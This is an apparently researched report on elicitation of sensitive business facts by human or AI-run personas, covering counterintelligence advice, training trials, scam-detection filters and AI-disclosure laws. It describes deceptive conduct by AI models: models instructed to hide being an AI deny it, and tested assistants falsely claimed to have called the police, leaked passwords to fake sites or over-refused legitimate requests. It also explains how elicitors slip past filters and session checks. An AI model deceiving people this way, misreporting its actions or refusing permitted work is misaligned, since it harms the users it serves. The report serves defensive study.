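American companies that hold security clearances must report elicitation, which DCSA classes as a "suspicious contact." The requirement covers attempts to obtain classified information without authorization, all contact with known or suspected intelligence officers, and any contact suggesting that a foreign service may be targeting an employee.

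DCSA acknowledges that elicitation is hard to recognize, so it asks employees to report any suspicious conversation and let security officers judge whether it was elicitation. It also suggests that employees tell their security officer when they have had to say "no" to someone. This may be the most practical advice in the leaflet, because people notice their own refusals more easily than they notice someone else's technique.

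Outside the cleared companies, reporting depends more on goodwill. In *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), the Canadian Security Intelligence Service encourages people who may be targets to contact their organization's corporate security office. If Ines works for a small supplier, her company may not have such an office.

### Guidance for approaches online

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) runs a campaign called "Think Before You Link" for people whom foreign services might approach through networking sites. NPSA's briefing pack for senior managers, *Think before you link*, summarizes the advice in four steps. Employees should ask whether they recognize the profile, realize that it could be a threat, report it to their security manager, and remove it from their network.

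The British government later added an app that helps people spot fake profiles. *New app to counter malicious approaches online* (2022) reported that more than 10,000 UK nationals had been targeted on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook in the previous year.

More recent guidance concentrates on false job offers. The *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) from MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, refers job seekers to NPSA's "Applicant Beware." According to Neighbourhood Alert's *Applicant Beware* (2026), a notice introducing this guidance to the public, it covers suspicious advertisements, how false recruiters behave, and when to report them and stop replying. The notice adds that job platforms attract applicants who, trying to stand out, have shared too much about their employer's business.

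The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's warning signs include the change of app and the escalating requests that the Five Eyes bulletin describes. It also lists:

- unusually high pay for remote or flexible work
- heavy praise, especially of someone with a government background
- a supposedly exclusive or one-off opportunity
- a recruiter who replies very quickly
- hiring and payment within weeks rather than months

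How to respond depends on the setting. At a conference, Ines can use the FBI's polite deflections to avoid a scene. Online, silence is less awkward, and NPSA's *Be vigilant online* advises against engaging with an unknown contact who could be hostile and recommends keeping a record.

### Checking identity through a second channel

Several agencies recommend checking a stranger's identity through a second channel, one that the stranger did not supply. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) tells job seekers to call a company on the number from its official website, not the one in the message. NPSA advises people who get an odd message from a friend's account to contact the friend some other way. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises against accepting a stranger's invitation to connect without such a check.

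The check works because an impostor usually controls only their own side of a single conversation. It should therefore work well against anyone who impersonates a real institution, as the attackers did in the recent campaign against people at Taiwanese research organizations. A phone call to the institution would have exposed the false invitation.

An invented organization is harder to catch this way. If the people behind a false consultancy also run its website and answer its phone, a call to the official number shows only that their story is consistent. Ines would learn more by asking a customer she already knows whether anyone has worked with the firm. Confirming that a consultant is real doesn't prove that his purpose is honest, since he may have a client he doesn't name or knows little about.

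### Does training change what people do?

The published figures for the "Think Before You Link" campaign mostly concern its audience. The Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reported more than 85,000 views from a short run of LinkedIn advertisements. NPSA recommends that organizations evaluate the campaign with surveys, focus groups and the number of reports from staff. But reports may increase because staff are more alert or because more strangers are approaching them, and neither would show that staff reveal less.

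Experiments on other kinds of social engineering are more informative. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The callers claimed that the researcher's computer was sending spam and asked the researcher to download and run a program to fix it. One or two weeks earlier, some researchers had received a leaflet about scams by email and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents.

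| Group | People phoned | Ran the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No campaign, or no memory of it | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| Campaign one week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Campaign two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

On these figures, the leaflet gave strong protection for a week and none after two weeks. But the smaller groups had so few people that one person changes the percentage by nine points. Bullée and colleagues report that the one-week group differed significantly from both other groups. With Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057 and 0.063).

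The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't recall the campaign as never having received it. They had planned to send the material to about two-thirds of the potential participants, yet they counted more than half of the people they phoned as not having received it, which suggests that several had forgotten the leaflet. The study therefore compares people who remembered the campaign with everyone else, and people who remember security leaflets may be more careful anyway. This makes the two-week result more worrying, because six people who remembered the campaign still ran the program.

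CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's own summary of this research, advises that one round of training is not enough and that repeating the same message doesn't work either. Part of the difficulty may be that people think the warnings are meant for somebody else, which Bullée and colleagues suggest as one reason staff absorbed so little of the leaflet. NZSIS head Andrew Hampton addressed the same belief when the Five Eyes bulletin came out, telling New Zealanders that espionage "is not something which just happens to other people."

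Warning people at the moment of the request, so that they have no time to forget, did not reduce disclosure when Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) tested it on visitors to a Dutch shopping district, in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*. There were signs that the warning increased disclosure. Asking visitors questions designed to make them think about cybercrime did not reduce it either. The researchers requested an email address, nine of the 18 digits of the visitor's bank account number, and details of online purchases. Overall, 79.1% gave an email address and 43.5% gave the bank digits.

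Warnings worked much better in the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, where the strongest one more than halved the share of mock secretaries who gave confidential details to an automated caller. This may be because an employer's rule tells people what to refuse and gives them an excuse to do so, whereas the Dutch shoppers had to decide for themselves. But the volunteers were also paid to follow the instructions, which they had received for that very task. Bullée's results suggest that the same warning might have had much less effect two weeks later.

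### The hospital trial

Pooled results make training look moderately useful. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis, combined experiments published between 2015 and 2021 and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. With a benefit of that size, the average trained person would do better than roughly 69% of untrained people.

The largest recent field trial found much less. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months. Each month, the organization sent everyone a simulated phishing email, and clicking the link counted as a failure. Employees who failed saw one of four kinds of training page, depending on their randomly assigned group, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

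Across the ten emails in the trial, the trained groups failed about 12% of the time and the control group nearly 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds of people had passed seven tests before failing the eighth.

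Few employees paid much attention to the training. Over half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one but did not finish, though the finishers may simply have been more conscientious. Ho and colleagues think this lack of attention helps explain why laboratory studies, whose volunteers may spend several minutes on a lesson, report larger benefits.

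The employees also took a compulsory security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had completed it and how often they clicked. This is some evidence against the course, but the study had no group that had never taken it, so a permanent benefit would have produced the same result. A permanent benefit is unlikely, though, because in earlier studies the researchers cite, gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months.

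They also cite an experiment in which training worked no better than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing another test. Much of training's benefit may therefore come from reminding people that the threat exists. A short reminder before a conference would be cheaper than a course and would arrive when people need it.

All these studies concern requests that the target can see and decide on, such as a link to click or a form to fill in, whereas elicitation offers no such moment of decision. No published experiment appears to have trained people to resist elicitation and later tested them with a human or machine elicitor. The closest are role-plays on the Scharff technique, in which many informants misjudged how much they had revealed even though they were on guard.

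### The advice applied to a language model

There are no direct experiments on how well each rule would work against a language model, so any judgment has to combine indirect evidence with reasoning. The last column of the table separates the two.

| Advice | Against an AI elicitor | Reason | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know which facts to protect | Transfers | The fact is worth the same whoever asks for it | Reasoning, with some support from Figueiredo and colleagues |
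| Post less about sensitive work | Transfers and matters more | A program can research a person for a few dollars or less | Cost measured, benefit of posting less not measured |
| Notice steering | Weakens | A program can spread a few questions over weeks of small talk | Partly measured: people found blunt chatbots intrusive but not sympathetic ones |
| Look for poor language | Fails | Current models write fluently in many languages | Fluency measured, for example in Finnish |
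| Look for haste or very quick replies | Weakens | The operator can slow the program down | Gressel and colleagues built an agent that did this |
| Be wary of a move to another app or a request for non-public facts | Transfers | The operator may still need both | Reasoning |
| Change the subject | Weakens | The program can try again next week | Reasoning |
| Ask "Why do you ask?" | Weakens | A model can invent a good reason in seconds | Reasoning |
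| Point to public sources or decline | Transfers | The answer gives away nothing new, however often it is repeated | Reasoning |
| Ask for a photograph | Fails online | Software can produce one | Reasoning, plus cases of fraud groups generating images |
| Check identity through a second channel | Transfers | Writing well gives no control over someone else's phone line | Reasoning |
| Report the contact | Transfers and may gain value | One persona may approach many people | Reasoning |
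| Remove the contact | Weakens | The operator can return with a new persona, at some cost | Reasoning |

Warning signs are most reliable when they come from the elicitor's needs. Even a charming program must eventually raise the subject its operator wants to learn about. An operator who fears detection still has a reason to move the conversation away from a site that looks for fake accounts. Signs that come from an elicitor's lack of skill or time are much less reliable, because a model can supply both.

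Outdated warning signs can do harm. NPSA's *Be vigilant online* still mentions poor spelling and grammar, and an employee who has learned to look for mistakes may trust a message more because it has none. The advice still helps people spot careless scammers, but agencies should at least add that good writing doesn't show a message is genuine.

Changing the subject is also less reliable against a program. An employee who does it several times may outlast a human elicitor, who has other targets and managers who want results, but a program loses almost nothing by waiting. If Ines relies on steering every conversation back to sailing, one failure is enough for the program to get the information. A fixed answer such as "I don't discuss deliveries" takes less effort to repeat.

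Typed conversation also helps the target, who has time to think and a record to check. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson note that a live phone call pressures people to answer before they have had time to think. NPSA's *Social engineering checklist* (2015) suggests replying, "Leave that with me and I'll get back to you." In a text chat, Ines can take that time without saying anything. At the conference bar she would have only her memory, but here she can reread the last month of messages, notice how often the pumps have come up, and show the whole exchange to a security officer.

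Some people protect themselves in ways that leaflets don't teach. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, for example, participants gave false details to blunt chatbots. This works only if people notice what information the chatbot is designed to collect, so it offers little protection against a subtler one. Asking the other party whether it is an AI is also unreliable, because an operator can instruct a model to deny it.

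### When one report is worth more

Reporting could become more useful if elicitors start using the same persona on many people. Suppose one persona writes to 400 engineers, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least two reports, enough to suggest a pattern, is about 91%. If the persona writes to only five people, the chance is about 0.1%. A vague report from Ines might mean little by itself, but combined with one from a shipyard, it could expose the whole operation.

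This depends on somebody comparing the reports, and the 400 engineers might work for dozens of companies, each with its own security officer or none. If the operator also varied the personas, investigators would have to look for similar stories and questions instead of a shared name. That is harder, but full transcripts would help, so NPSA's advice to keep a record is worth following.

The larger obstacle is that when elicitation succeeds, the target notices nothing to report. A company could get around this by asking staff to report certain events even when nothing seems suspicious, such as a new online contact asking about a protected subject or wanting to move to a private app after discussing work. DCSA's suggestion about refusals uses similar reasoning. Such rules would produce many reports of innocent contact, so they would suit a short list of sensitive subjects better than everything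 a company does.

### The cost of suspicion

Most strangers who ask engineers about their work are interested in engineering. Suppose Ines meets 1,000 new professional contacts over her career, and five of them are elicitors. Her training leads her to suspect three of the five, along with 10% of the honest people. She suspects about 103 people in total and is right about three. These numbers are invented, but elicitors are probably rare enough that most suspicions will be wrong even when the training is good.

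If Ines cut off everyone she suspected, she would lose about 100 honest contacts, including some customers and future colleagues. Her employer would lose too, because it sends her to conferences to meet such people. Hampton made a similar concession when NZSIS published the bulletin: "We're not saying don't use social media or professional networking sites." The advice was only to avoid advertising a security clearance or sensitive work on those sites.

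This is a good argument for the mild replies on the FBI's list. If Ines tells an honest consultant that she would have to clear something with her security office, he will change the subject. Calling his company's official number takes a few minutes and shouldn't offend him. These responses do little harm when the suspicion is wrong, so Ines can use them often.

Suspicion can also fall on the wrong people. An employee who has read about Chinese intelligence may start avoiding Chinese colleagues, which is unfair to them and doesn't help much. The FBI notes in the American edition of the Five Eyes bulletin that the recruiters it describes claim to be in other countries. DCSA's reporting rule covers attempts to get classified information "regardless of nationality," which directs attention to what people ask for. This focus will be even more important if the elicitor is a program, because its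 operator can give its persona any nationality.

### Fewer people who know the answer

Training achieved little in the hospital trial, so an organization might do better to limit who knows a sensitive fact than to rely on everyone's vigilance. Suppose an elicitor approaches each person who knows the delivery date once, and each is as likely to reveal it as the hospital's employees were to click on a phishing link. The table shows the chance that at least one person reveals the date.

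| | Ten people know | Three people know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained (13.8% each) | 77% | 36% |
| Trained (12.0% each) | 72% | 32% |

Training lowers the risk by four or five percentage points, while telling seven fewer people lowers it by about 40 points. The exact figures mean little, because clicking a link is very different from accidentally revealing a date, and colleagues who work together may make the same mistakes. But the pattern would be similar at other modest rates. An elicitor needs only one person to talk, so making each person slightly more cautious reduces the overall risk only a little when many people know the secret.

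Restricting access also has drawbacks. The shipyard has to plan around the pumps, and Ines can't do her job without knowing when they will leave. If only three people know something, they become more obvious targets. And restrictions are likely to miss the harmless-looking fragments that the mosaic theory is about.

A company can still break some of the links between fragments. If Ines's order sheet showed a batch number instead of the customer's project, she could complain about a late batch without revealing anything about the radar. This wouldn't work if she already knew which pumps the radar uses, as the chief engineer of a small supplier probably would.

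Employers can also give people less reason to complain to strangers. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends frequent, open communication with staff and easy access to help with money, careers and mental health, including for people who are leaving. The center presents this as protection against recruitment, but it might have helped with Daniel too. If Ines had been able to talk to her manager about her bad spring, she might have said less about it at the conference.

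Some people will always need to know the date, so they still need to be vigilant. But a company with only three such people can brief each of them in person the day before the trade conference or the regatta.

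## Safeguards in models, platforms and law

A company that runs a language model or a messaging service could stop an elicitor before Ines, the pump engineer, has to notice anything, by blocking messages, warning recipients or closing the sender's account. But it first has to recognize the elicitation, and a well-run approach shows few signs of it.

### Why filters miss friendly messages

Suppose a filter scans everything that Daniel, the false consultant, sends to Ines. He asks how the mast repair went, complains about a late project, and two days later remarks that the shipyard must have had all its pumps by April. None of these messages contains a threat, a link or a request for money, and honest people send similar ones every day. Daniel's purpose becomes apparent only when the messages are read together, or alongside similar questions that someone is sending a shipyard worker from another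 account.

Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters that AI companies offer to developers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering a week of trust-building before the scammer asks for money. For comparison, it also wrote tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message in it.

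| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on urgent threats, but no filter correctly identified romance-baiting. The filters did flag some romance-baiting dialogues, but the researchers found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for instance, flagged an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. It flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, perhaps mostly because each had at least 210 turns and one mistaken flag was enough for a dialogue to count.

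The OpenAI and Google filters are designed to detect abusive language rather than fraud, so only Llama Guard had much chance of passing. The dialogues were also synthetic, because the researchers could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. All three filters are now old, and nobody appears to have published a 2026 retest. A newer filter might well catch more scams, but if it still checks one message at a time, it will miss questions that look harmless on their own, such as the one about a mast.

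### Reading the whole conversation

Another approach is to judge the conversation as a whole. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, built a simulator, SE-VSim, to generate test conversations. One language model played a false recruiter, journalist or funding agency seeking personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Another played the target, whose personality was high or low on one of five standard traits. Each conversation lasted ten turns. The simulator produced 900 attacks and, for comparison, 450 harmless conversations in which the first model's instructions omitted the hidden goal.

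The researchers then built a detector, SE-OmniGuard, which works in four steps:

1. A small model checks whether the other party is exploiting the target's personality.
2. A second check looks for known tactics, such as claiming authority or doing favors.
3. A third looks for attempts to obtain sensitive information.
4. A larger model reads these findings and decides whether the conversation is an attack.

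SE-OmniGuard was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the best existing system the researchers tried. They report no false-alarm rate, but they give an F1 score of 0.815, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right. If half the test conversations were attacks, the accuracy and F1 score together imply that the detector wrongly flagged about one in five harmless conversations.

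Existing detectors did best on failed attacks, in which the attacker kept asking openly. They had more trouble when the attacker had won the target's trust but not yet obtained anything, which is when a warning would help most. SE-OmniGuard did better on these cases, though the attackers and targets were simulated.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports much better results for a newer system, which missed two of 128 scams and wrongly flagged four of 150 harmless conversations. All four were innocent wrong-number exchanges, and many romance-baiting scams also begin with a wrong-number message. But a scam usually leads to a request for money, while an elicitor may never make a request that stands out.

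### Warning the target in time

A warning is of little use to Ines after she has mentioned the warehouse, but many detectors have been tested only on complete conversations. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), which reports 72.5% accuracy at predicting how scam conversations turn out, lists this as a limitation. *PreScam* (2026) uses 11,573 scam conversations drawn from real users' reports. The models tested on them detected some warning signs but had difficulty tracking how the risk grew from turn to turn.

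In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) showed five models 300 invented conversations about renting a home, a few messages at a time. At each of up to five points, the model had to choose whether the renter should continue, verify something, be wary or stop. Any choice except "continue" counted as stepping in. The model also had to identify what was wrong, such as a contact with no authority or an unauthorized payment route.

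| Model | Stepped in during scams | Stepped in during honest chats | First diagnosis correct, when it stepped in during a scam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

Llama intervened more often in honest chats than in scams, so its warnings would mislead users more than help them. Wording also affected how often it intervened, from 32.5% of scams with typical scam wording to only 17.5% of those with neutral wording. An elicitor who writes with a good model would use little of the wording that triggers it.

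Claude Sonnet 4.6, by far the newest of the five, did very well, and always stepped in before the contact made the harmful request. It was weaker with contacts who had no real control over the property they were offering. It stepped in during 51 of those 60 conversations, but its first diagnosis was correct in only 16. A wrong diagnosis can lead people to check the wrong thing. For example, a renter might phone the agency and confirm that the agent works there, but never ask whether the agent has the right to let the flat.

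Every scam in this test ended with a request to upload documents and pay a fee, and the scammers' messages were fixed in advance. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on conversations in which the other party only wants to hear about someone's work.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a messaging service carries a million conversations, of which 100 are elicitation. A detector as accurate as the newer system described above would catch about 98 of them. It would also flag 2.7% of the other 999,900, or about 27,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 276 would be correct.

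For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A test with 150 harmless conversations is far too small to confirm a rate that low. To be reasonably confident of it, researchers would need to test roughly 30,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the service does after an alarm. It could not close 27,000 innocent people's accounts, and staff would need 2,250 hours to read the flagged conversations at five minutes each. Privately telling a user that a new contact keeps bringing up her company's deliveries would do much less harm if the alarm was false. But users would see such a note in about one harmless conversation in 37, and many would probably learn to ignore it.

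The detector also has to read all one million conversations to find the 100. SE-OmniGuard needs to know the target's personality as well, which Kumarage and colleagues say a practical version would have to infer from signals such as past interactions. A service that did this would hold a record of how each user is most easily manipulated, which an elicitor would want to steal.

Running the detector on Ines's own phone would avoid much of this. It would also suit services with end-to-end encryption, where the company cannot read messages in transit. But a detector with access only to Ines's phone cannot connect her conversation with the shipyard worker's.

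### Judging accounts rather than conversations

False alarms are less of a problem when investigators judge an account by all its conversations. Suppose every account has 20 conversations, and investigators examine only accounts with at least ten flagged. With the same detector, an honest account would average about half a flagged conversation and would almost never reach ten by chance, while an elicitor's account would have nearly 20. This estimate is too optimistic because the detector's mistakes are not random. A genuine recruiter who writes to strangers all day might have every conversation flagged.

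AI companies have an advantage over messaging services because they can see the operator's instructions to the model. Daniel's message about the mast is harmless, unlike an instruction to befriend a pump engineer and learn her delivery dates. OpenAI and others have based many of their announced bans mainly on what operators typed into the models.

A careful operator can split the work across sessions, researching Ines in one, inventing a survey in another and translating messages in a third. *Magnet* (2026) addresses a similar problem in other kinds of misuse, such as requesting a login form in one session and code for sending emails in another. Checking each session separately finds nothing wrong, so Magnet has a language model list what the assistant supplied in each session, then combines the lists. This method might work for elicitation, but a biography, a survey and a translation are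 ordinary office work even when combined. The method also fails if the operator uses a different account for each task.

An operator whose AI account is banned can still keep up the friendship with the target. Ines knows Daniel through his profile on a networking site, so his employers can continue the conversation with another model or write the messages themselves. Closing the profile disrupts the operation more, because a new one would have no shared history with her. An AI company that bans an operator therefore needs to tell the networking site, though the two companies may know the same person under different names.

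Identity checks make profiles harder to replace. A site that asks for a work email address can stop Daniel from claiming to work for a well-known firm. But like a call to a company's official number, this check won't expose an invented consultancy or an undisclosed client. Checking an identity document works only if its owner is the one typing, and scam groups already buy other people's documents.

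Stores that host custom chatbots could take a simpler step and check each chatbot's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, before publishing it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* notes that OpenAI's store alone had more than three million custom chatbots. Software could search their prompts for instructions to collect personal details. This would catch careless operators, but it could also flag many legitimate chatbots that have to ask for a name or an age.

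These company checks on prompts do not apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. Zhan and colleagues ran all their data-collecting chatbots on such models, hosted at their own university. Two of the three models took up less than 20 gigabytes, small enough to run without a server. In preliminary tests, all three gave replies similar to those of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A developer also cannot add a safeguard to a copy that someone has already downloaded. The messaging service can still act against the profile, but it has access only to the friendly messages in the conversation.

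### Whether a model admits to being an AI

An elicitor would have to take more care if a target could find out that Daniel is a program by asking. Gressel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, using the persona from their seven-day experiment, which included instructions to keep a human identity. They asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model identified itself as an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

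Those models are old, but researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since run two similar tests on newer ones. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six models under 35 sets of instructions. *RealityTest* (2026) covers 17 text models and six speech models, using questions written or spoken by people in five languages. The table shows how often models said they were an AI when asked directly. The last row covers only the three best text models and the three best speech models.

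| Test | No assigned character | Playing a character or role | Told to hide being an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gressel and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| Gausen and colleagues, text | Near 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

Some newer models are much more open than older ones about being an AI when their instructions don't mention the subject. Across the roles in *RealityTest*, GPT-4o disclosed this in 13% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 86%. But models stop being so open when they are instructed to hide it. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in nearly 90% of cases when it had no role, but in less than 5% when told to hide it. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may behave differently.

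A model may also stay in character without being told to hide anything. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports on 16 open-weight models that answered questions about their knowledge and expertise. They mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when given professional roles. Permission to answer honestly about their nature raised the disclosure rate from 23% to 67%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how models interpret a role, which developers could probably correct through training.

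Gausen and colleagues recommend training models to answer truthfully whenever someone directly asks about their identity, whatever role the operator has assigned. When they added a rule requiring this to the instructions, models that had also been told to hide their identity still disclosed it less than 25% of the time. Someone with the right skills could undo the honesty training in an open-weight model.

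Even a model that always answered honestly would help only people who ask whether it is an AI. For *RealityTest*, 784 people in 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and said what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real person. Ines would have the same worry about a real consultant.

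### Laws that require disclosure

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. This duty was originally set to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to identify chatbots therefore appears to have started on time.

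The article is poorly suited to countering espionage, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a foreign service would be unlikely to obey it anyway. It will probably mainly affect honest companies and the developers whose models elicitors use. Gausen and colleagues point out that the European and Californian rules give little guidance on how to disclose reliably in a live conversation. A small label on a website may satisfy a regulator, but an operator who connects the same model to a messaging app can leave the label out.

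California's Senate Bill 1001, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A program that poses as Daniel to learn a delivery date does neither, so the law probably doesn't cover it. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbots to tell users they are not human, but those laws are aimed at openly run services.

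Disclosure laws also don't stop an operator from running an openly artificial chatbot while hiding what the conversations are for. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues suggests that an AI label alone would not stop people from talking about themselves. Privacy law governs what the operator does with their answers.

### When the target is an AI assistant

An elicitor may not need to talk to Ines if she has an AI assistant that reads her email and answers her messages. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published two tests of such assistants in November 2026. In both, a language model posed as a relative, colleague or other contact and tried to deceive an assistant using simulated apps. An attack succeeded if it obtained money or sensitive information, so the results cover fraud as well as elicitation.

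*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. On the Chinese-language tasks, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases and against the small Qwen3-8B in 84.3%. Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have verified. Some assistants falsely said that they had called the police.

In the other test, *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added forged pictures, documents and websites. Success rates against seven newer models ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In a separate comparison, the forgeries raised the success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the assistants checked more claims when they saw them.

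On the Chinese-language tasks, safety instructions cut the success rate of attacks from 34.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and, in the earlier test, from 18.1% to 0.6% for GPT-5.4. But some of this safety comes from refusing legitimate requests as well, often enough that an employer would soon switch the assistant off. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests without the extra instructions and 55% with them. Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model in the second test, refused 32.1%.

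In the two tests, the researchers varied what the attacker knew and whether the assistant could check a story with someone else. They did not vary how much information the assistant could reach, so neither test shows how much limiting its access would help. In the first test, attacks succeeded much more often at the level where checking became impossible. The researchers attribute the rise to the loss of checking, but the attacker also knew much more about the user at that level, so the two effects are hard to separate.

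The failures still suggest that access matters. In one recurring pattern, the assistant opened a fake website, fetched the user's real password from a password manager and typed it in. Without access to the password manager, it could not have done that, however thoroughly the attacker had fooled it. Similarly, if Ines lets her assistant read her calendar but not her order sheets, it can still arrange a meeting with Daniel, but it can reveal the delivery date only if she has written it in the calendar.
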